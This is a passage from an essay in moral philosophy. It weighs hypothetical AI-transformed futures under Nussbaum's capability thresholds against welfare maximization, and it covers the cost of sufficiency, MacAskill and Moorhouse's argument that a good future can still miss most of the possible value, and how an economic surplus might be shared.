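| Well-being of each | 90 | 40 | 50 |
| Total well-being | 900 billion | 400 billion | 500 trillion |
| Life | Met | Met | Met, unless someone deletes them |
| Bodily health | Met | Met | Mostly lapses |
| Bodily integrity | Met | Met | Missed if others can edit them |
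| Senses, imagination and thought | Met | Met | Doubtful |
| Emotions | Met | Met | Missed, without attachments |
| Practical reason | Doubtful | Met | Missed |
| Affiliation | Doubtful | Met | Missed |
| Other species | Met | Met | May lapse |
| Play | Met | Met | Missed |
| Control over one's environment | Missed | Met | Missed |

A maximizer ranks Digital Contentment highest and Slow Growth lowest. Slow Growth ranks highest by Nussbaum's standard because it is the only one of the three futures that meets every threshold.

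People in Abundance might still hold elections, but if their votes change nothing, they are like the woman who has a legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from a polling station. To find out whether they have a real say, we would have to ask whether policy would change if most of them wanted it to. It is doubtful that they meet the threshold for practical reason, because they can plan their private lives but cannot influence the conditions under which they live. It is also doubtful that they meet the threshold for affiliation, which includes being treated as an equal.

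The other capabilities in Abundance are also less secure than the table suggests. People have food and medical care only as long as those in charge keep providing them. In *Disadvantage*, Wolff and de-Shalit count this kind of insecurity as a disadvantage in itself. A maximizer can take account of it too. Suppose that if those in charge lost interest, everyone's well-being would fall from 90 to 2. If *p* is the chance that they keep providing, expected well-being is 90*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is more than Slow Growth's 40 whenever *p* is above about 43 percent. So a maximizer who thinks the chance is only one in three will prefer Slow Growth, as Nussbaum does.

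They still disagree even if the abundance is certain to last. Nussbaum would say that people there are like well-kept dependants and that their comfort does not make up for their dependence. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar comparison with farm cattle, housed and fed by a system they neither understand nor influence. A critic could answer that one vote among ten billion was never worth much, and that few people would give up more than half their well-being to keep it. This objection is serious if we consider each voter separately, but people in Abundance lose the power to change course together, including the power to undo the arrangement if they come to regret it. A person can benefit from living where a majority can correct a mistake, even without sharing that majority's view.

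Digital Contentment is harder to judge because the verdict depends on whether its inhabitants are sentient and have entitlements. If they are persons, ten trillion of them fall short. If they feel nothing, total well-being is zero and a maximizer has no reason to want this future. But as in the empty-future problem, there would also be no shortfalls, so a rule that only minimizes shortfalls would rank a world of unfeeling machines equal to Slow Growth, and above any realistic version of Slow Growth in which a few people fall short.

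### What would enough cost?

Suppose that 20,000 dollars a year would pay for the material side of the ten capabilities, such as food, housing, health care and schooling. For eight billion people, this comes to 160 trillion dollars a year. World output is roughly 120 trillion at market exchange rates, or 15,000 dollars per person, so even equal sharing would not be enough. Adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, world output is closer to 200 trillion. The bill would then be about four fifths of world output, which is still out of reach in practice because a large part of output has to go to investment.

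If AI raised output a hundredfold, the same bill would be 160 trillion out of 12,000 trillion, or about 1.3 percent. That increase would take about 200 years at the recent growth rate of 2.3 percent a year, or about 25 years at 20 percent, which some people think AI could make possible. In either case, poverty would no longer be a problem of scarcity, and a government could not justify it by saying that it lacked the money.

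The figure of 1.3 percent is low partly because it assumes a fixed threshold. If the material threshold were half of average income, it would rise to 750,000 dollars per person in the richer world, and meeting it would cost half of output however rich the world became. If the threshold were the highest level that society could sustain for everyone, as *Sufficiency re-examined* proposes, meeting it would take everything available for people to live on.

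Prices could also rise. Suppose each person spends 15,000 of the 20,000 dollars on things made with land and energy, and competition from AI companies makes these five times as expensive. Each person then needs 80,000 dollars, and the total is 640 trillion. This is only 5.3 percent of the larger output, so the world could easily afford it. But somebody would have to raise the payments as prices rose, and people without political power could not force anyone to do so. Someone still receiving 20,000 dollars would be destitute in an extremely rich world, which is how Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment might happen.

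Some capabilities may be impossible to buy. A government can pay for polling stations, but citizens won't have a real say if those in power intend to ignore them. Friendship and equal treatment are similar. The 2026 Human Development Report offers some evidence about Nussbaum's capability to live in relation to other species, through a new index of whether nature is accessible, respected and protected in 152 countries and territories. NDTV Profit's *Human Development Stalls At Historic Low As Poorest Nations Fall Further Behind* gives average scores of 0.62 for countries at the lower end of human development and 0.61 for those at the higher end. These averages may hide large differences between countries, but they give no sign that getting richer by itself improves people's relationship with nature.

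A target of 20,000 dollars per person could therefore be dangerous if governments treated it as the only standard. People in Abundance receive far more than that, but if they had given up political control in exchange, they would have no means of protecting their income. This suggests that people should secure political control before AI makes most of their work unnecessary, while they still have bargaining power, even if doing so slows growth.

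### The value a good-enough future gives up

A maximizer could agree with all of this and still think Slow Growth is a terrible waste. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a future that most of us would call a utopia, with happy and free people, no war, and a flourishing natural world. They argue that even this future could fall far short of the best one we could achieve, because it might get one important thing wrong, such as mistreating digital minds or leaving almost all the resources beyond Earth unused.

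They argue in part that the value of a future may be the product of several factors rather than their sum. Suppose there are five factors, such as how many beings exist, how well their lives go and how well society uses its resources. A civilization that gets each factor 70 percent right achieves 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, of the possible value. If it gets four completely right and the fifth only 1 percent right, it achieves 1 percent. On this view, a future that is good enough for everyone in it might easily miss almost all of the possible value.

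In the table, the total well-being in Slow Growth is 0.08 percent of the total in Digital Contentment. The maximizer can make a much better objection with a fourth future, Flourishing, in which ten trillion digital persons have friends, freedom and political rights, and each has a well-being of 60. Flourishing also meets every threshold, so a standard that stops at the threshold ranks it equal to Slow Growth, while the maximizer considers it 1,500 times as good. This objection is better because nobody in Flourishing is deprived of anything, whereas the minds in Digital Contentment are lonely and have no choices.

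The threshold theorist can reply that nobody in Slow Growth is deprived either, because the ten trillion digital persons never exist there. This answers the charge that Slow Growth is unjust. But MacAskill and Moorhouse are asking how good a future is, and it seems strange to say that a universe full of free and happy people is no better than one happy planet.

A better reply is that we should be less confident in the arithmetic. The factor of 1,500 depends on value growing in proportion to the number of good lives. If an extra trillion lives adds less value once there are already many, Slow Growth may have a large share of the achievable value. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss views on which value has an upper limit, and they do not think such views generally make a nearly ideal future easy to reach. But anyone unsure which view of value is correct has a reason not to sacrifice people's entitlements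 for a gain that exists on only some of those views.

The threshold theorist can also point out that Slow Growth keeps Flourishing possible. People who are educated, free to argue and in control of their institutions can decide later to settle other planets or create digital persons. People in Abundance cannot make such decisions, and in Digital Contentment nobody is left who could. If we don't yet know what the best future is, meeting the thresholds first looks like a sensible way to find out. A maximizer may well accept this as a strategy rather than a principle, and would drop it if they became confident enough that people in Slow Growth would never use their freedom to build anything larger, or that waiting would lose too much value.

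### Who gets the other 98.7 percent?

If output grew a hundredfold and the threshold stayed fixed, 11,840 trillion dollars a year would remain after everyone's material needs were met. Nussbaum's list does not specify what to do with it. People could spend it on larger houses, science, wildlife, new digital persons or a reserve for their descendants, or they could work less and produce a tenth as much.

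The surplus may be smaller than the calculation suggests. If shortfalls have absolute priority, insatiable entitlements of the kind Stein describes, such as research into the last incurable diseases, could absorb the whole 11,840 trillion. Whether the surplus is large or non-existent depends on where a society caps such claims, which the thresholds alone do not determine.

Most sufficientarians are also indifferent to how people share benefits above the threshold, and this indifference matters much more when nearly all income is above it. Suppose a thousand owners of AI companies divided the surplus equally. Each would receive 11.84 trillion dollars a year, almost 600 million times as much as a person living on 20,000. No material threshold rules this out, but the threshold for political control very probably does, because it is hard to see how anyone else could have a real say next to people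 with that much money. Nussbaum's standard therefore limits extreme concentration indirectly, but the limit depends on how far a country can keep money out of politics. If laws could fully insulate elections, courts and the press from wealth, and nobody looked down on people with ordinary incomes, the standard would give us no reason to object to the owners' wealth.

Somebody also has to decide how to use the surplus. Nussbaum would leave this to citizens, which works for choices people can revisit, such as how much to spend on parks. It is less satisfactory for choices that bind everyone afterwards, such as sending out self-copying machines to claim other star systems. Everyone who made such a choice or lived with its result could be above every threshold, and the standard would then provide no basis for judging whether the citizens had chosen well.
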